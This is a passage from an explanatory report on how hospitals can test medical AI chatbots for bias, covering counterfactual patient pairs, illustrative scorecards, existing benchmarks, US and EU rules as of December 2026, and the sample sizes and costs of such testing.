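In other pairs, the advice should stay the same. The evaluator needs to run these pairs repeatedly and record the size and direction of any difference to separate bias from ordinary variation. These pairs measure only consistency, so a chatbot that wrongly told everyone with chest pain to rest would pass them all.

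To catch that chatbot, the evaluation also needs realistic cases with known answers from every group the system will serve. Language is one way to define a group. *HealMed* tested 14 models on the same questions in nine languages, using translations corrected by medical experts. On questions with fixed answers, average accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. Differences between languages varied greatly by model. For the five commercial models, the gap between languages with plenty of digital text and languages with less was only 1.9 to 5.5 points.

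Someone then has to read the answers for stereotypes. Comparing the two answers from a pair side by side helps, because a remark about family support may look harmless until the reader notices that only the older patient got it. An LLM can sort thousands of answers, but people should check a sample of those it passes as well as those it flags.

Some test cases should leave out a fact that matters, such as whether a 30-year-old woman who asks about lisinopril is pregnant. A good answer includes that question or explains what to do whether or not she is pregnant, and an answer that assumes she isn't would fail. In an emergency, the advice to call an ambulance should still come before any questions.

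Attributes can also combine in ways that separate tests miss. These invented figures show a system's accuracy for four groups of equal size:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| White patients | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Both races | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A model could give Black women wrong answers twice as often as Black men, yet show no gap when results are reported only by race or only by sex. Testing every combination of traits is rarely practical, since two sexes, six racial categories, four age bands and three income levels already make 144 groups. Counterfactual pairs can cover many of these groups because the same case can be reused for each, but some groups may have no real patients. The evaluator should therefore name the most worrying combinations in advance.

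The same cases should also run with indirect cues, using several names and dialects, and with details such as insurance or arrival by ambulance.

All these tests have to use the exact configuration that patients or doctors will use, including the model version, system prompt, temperature, stored memory and any connection to health records. For example, an evaluator could run the chest pain case once with an empty record and once with a record showing an old diagnosis of panic disorder. When the supplier updates the model, the hospital should repeat at least a fixed subset of the cases.

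### Test what doctors do with the advice

Equal advice can still lead to unequal care. Suppose a system recommends an urgent scan for 20% of patients in each of two groups, and doctors follow the recommendation 90% of the time in one group and 70% in the other. Then 18% of the first group and 14% of the second get a scan, a difference that a test of the model alone would miss.

A hospital can first run the system on real patients without showing anyone the results, and compare its advice with what later happened to those patients. The triage study from UT Southwestern made this kind of comparison using past records. The hospital can then give the advice to some clinicians but not others, and compare their decisions for each patient group. After launch, it can track missed diagnoses, time to treatment and deaths.

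Evaluators need to choose outcomes carefully, because some depend on patients' access to care. If the hospital counts a missed diagnosis only when the patient comes back, a group that can't afford a second visit will seem to have few missed diagnoses. Deaths are easier to count fairly, but they are so rare for most complaints that a single hospital might need years of data to detect a difference between groups.

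### A scorecard with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital compares two models. Model A never changes its advice based on who the patient is. Model B usually changes its advice when it should, but sometimes also when it shouldn't. All the numbers below are invented.

| Check | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice stayed the same when it should (900 pairs) | 900 (100%) | 810 (90%) |
| Advice changed correctly when it should (100 pairs) | 0 (0%) | 85 (85%) |
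| **All 1,000 pairs** | **90.0%** | **89.5%** |
| Emergencies recognised, best-served group | 92% | 93% |
| Emergencies recognised, worst-served group | 71% | 88% |
| Asked about a missing fact that mattered | 10% | 80% |
| Answers with a stereotyped remark | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Model A has the best overall score. But it would give pregnant women the same answer about lisinopril as everyone else, and it misses 29% of emergencies in the group where it performs worst.

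The overall score depends on the mix of pairs. If w is the share in which the advice should stay the same, the scores are:

Model A = w

Model B = 0.90w + 0.85(1 − w) = 0.85 + 0.05w

Model A scores higher than Model B whenever w is above about 0.895. By choosing 900 pairs of one kind and 100 of the other, the evaluator therefore decided which model won, perhaps without noticing. With 500 of each, Model A would score 50% and Model B 87.5%.

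Equal weights don't solve the problem, because an average treats all failures alike. Model B changed its advice in 90 pairs when it shouldn't have, and its score is 89.5% regardless of whether women or men got the less urgent advice. If women got it in 46 of those pairs and men in 44, the signed difference is about 0.2 points, and random variation could explain most of the changes. If the split is 85 to 5, the difference is 8.9 points against women.

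A hospital would do better to set a minimum for each row before testing, based on the harm a failure could do, and not let a good result in one row make up for a bad one in another. Some failures, such as telling anyone with two hours of chest tightness to rest, should be enough on their own to rule out using the system. Model A fails by this standard, and Model B might too.

### What existing tests cover

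No existing benchmark covers the whole sequence. EquityMedQA (Pfohl et al., 2024) comes closest on stereotypes and counterfactual pairs. It has seven sets of questions, most of which people or an LLM wrote to provoke biased answers. Physicians, health equity experts and ordinary users rate the answers. For the pairs, raters also judge whether the ideal answers should differ, so a justified difference need not count as bias. But EquityMedQA has no answer key, and the provocative questions don't measure how often bias arises in ordinary use.

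OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each one that add or subtract points, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. For example, if an answer can earn 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about medicines, a model that does only the first scores 10/15, or 67%. Some conversations test whether the model asks for missing context or adapts its advice to local resources. But the benchmark reports results by theme and has no matched pairs of patients. A 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, uses real chats with clinicians. Each real chat involves only one patient, so somebody would have to write a second version to test whether another patient would get different advice.

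*HealMed* scores its item on demographic bias as 1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for no, and leaves it out of a model's overall score. The judge, GPT-5.5, found such bias in fewer than 3% of answers in every language group.

That figure is weak evidence of fairness. Many of the questions, such as one about adding quinoa and spirulina to fish feed, give a model no opportunity to treat groups differently. The researchers compared the judge with medical experts on five other criteria, but not on this one. Agreement on those five ranged from good in Thai (a concordance of 0.77, where 1 is perfect) to poor in Japanese (0.11).

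System cards, the reports that AI labs publish with new models, can include both health and bias tests without testing whether the health advice is biased. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 reported results from HealthBench, a health test, and BBQ, a bias test, in separate sections. BBQ uses questions about everyday situations to test whether a model falls back on a stereotype when the text doesn't settle the answer. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 also reported BBQ results. A model can do well on both HealthBench and BBQ and still rate women's chest pain as less urgent than men's.

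| | Advice should change | Advice should stay the same | Accuracy by group | Stereotyped text | Missing details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfohl and colleagues' EquityMedQA | Partly, through raters' judgment | Yes, 323 pairs | No answer key | Yes | Not directly |
| HealthBench | Partly, for the user's circumstances | No | No | Only where a criterion mentions it | Yes |
| *HealMed* | No | No | By language | One item | No |
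| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 system cards | No | Not for medical advice | No | Everyday situations only | Through HealthBench, for GPT-5 |

### Reporting standards

Reporting standards help readers judge an evaluation but don't set a threshold for passing. STANDING Together is an international group's set of 29 recommendations for health datasets. People who publish a dataset should describe which groups it includes, how they defined the categories, and which groups are missing and why. People who use it to build or test a system should identify the groups at risk of harm, report performance for each, and explain any gaps. Following these recommendations would reveal that a dataset had only four American Indian patients, but it wouldn't correct the shortage.

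TRIPOD-LLM, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, is a checklist for studies of LLMs in healthcare. Researchers who follow it describe the intended patients and users, the make-up of the data, the prompts, the model version and, if they used patient records, the patients' characteristics. They also discuss fairness when they interpret the results. A study could satisfy the checklist without testing any counterfactual pairs, so readers still have to check whether it did.

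### US law in December 2026

The main US rule applies to hospitals, clinics, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. Under section 92.210 of the eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), they must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". The term covers anything that supports clinical decisions, from a paper formula to an LLM. Since 1 May 2025, these organisations have also had two continuing duties:

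- to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure any of those attributes
- to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they find.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the wider regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The other provisions, including the section on decision tools, remain in force (Federal Register, 2026).

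The rule doesn't require a particular test, a maximum gap between groups or a public report. It doesn't cover a company that sells a chatbot directly to patients unless the company itself receives federal health funding. Its list of attributes leaves out income and housing, which produced some of the largest changes in the audits. The duty to search for tools works better for a formula with a race term than for an LLM that infers race from a name. A hospital that checked only whether race was an input would have missed the risk score that predicted costs.

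Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about predictive tools. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to disclose 31 facts about any such tool they supply. These include the intended population, training data, known risks and performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The HTI-5 rule, which the government finalised in October 2026, removes this "model card" requirement (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026).

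The official text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December 2026, except for some parts that take effect on 1 January 2027. After that, hospitals will still have to identify tools that use race or sex, but they may need contracts that give them the right to that information.

The FDA regulates some medical AI software as medical devices. By law, software that supports clinicians can be exempt if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, but that software counts as a device only if its maker intends it for a medical use. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices report performance by subgroup, such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. Guidance isn't binding, and a device could be equally accurate for every group but still change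 its advice when the patient's name changes.

### EU law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act treats many medical AI systems as high-risk, including medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Developers of high-risk systems will have to check training and test data for bias, take steps to prevent and correct it, and, where appropriate, tell users how well the system works for particular groups.

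These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, as the law firm CMS explains. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

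The rules for devices may change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a December 2025 proposal that would make the EU's medical device law the main framework for these devices. Even when the duties apply, the Act sets no limit on how far accuracy may differ between groups. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't intend for medical use may fall outside the high-risk rules, even if many patients consult it.

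### Practical objections

Many hospitals don't know which groups their patients belong to. Records may leave race blank or contain a receptionist's guess. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem because the evaluator writes the patient's details, but measuring accuracy by group requires real patient data.

Guessing the group from names and addresses tends to hide gaps. Suppose two groups are the same size and the guess is right for 80% of the people assigned to each. If the guessing errors are unrelated to the system's accuracy:

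measured gap = (0.8 − 0.2) × true gap

A true gap of 10 points would then look like 6. It's better to ask patients and explain why, though those who decline may differ from those who answer.

Small groups are harder to deal with. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, an evaluator needs this many people with the disease in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

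If 5% of patients have the disease, a hospital needs about 4,000 patients per group to find 196 with the disease in each. If the smaller group makes up 2% of its patients, it would need about 200,000 patients in total. Searching old records for people known to have had the disease takes much less work, because the hospital then needs only the 196 per group. Several hospitals could also combine their results. If the numbers are still too small, the report should give the wide confidence interval and avoid describing the groups as equal.

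In the EU, privacy law is now a weaker reason for not collecting data on race or health. The EU's 2026 amendments allow developers and users of AI systems to process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers and users must show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't do, restrict access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

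They also can't pass the data to anyone else, so hospitals can't easily pool patient records. Each hospital could instead run the same test and share only totals, such as "caught 18 of 20 heart attacks". Small totals may still need protection, because a count of one or two can identify a patient.

Staff time costs more than computing. Running 200 cases in 12 versions, five times each, produces 12,000 answers, which would cost $240 at an assumed two cents per answer. If two clinicians each spend 15 minutes per case on the answer key, they need 100 hours between them. Hospitals can share that work, start with the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, and reuse the cases after each model update. They should keep some cases private, because a model may have been trained on published ones and learned the expected answers.
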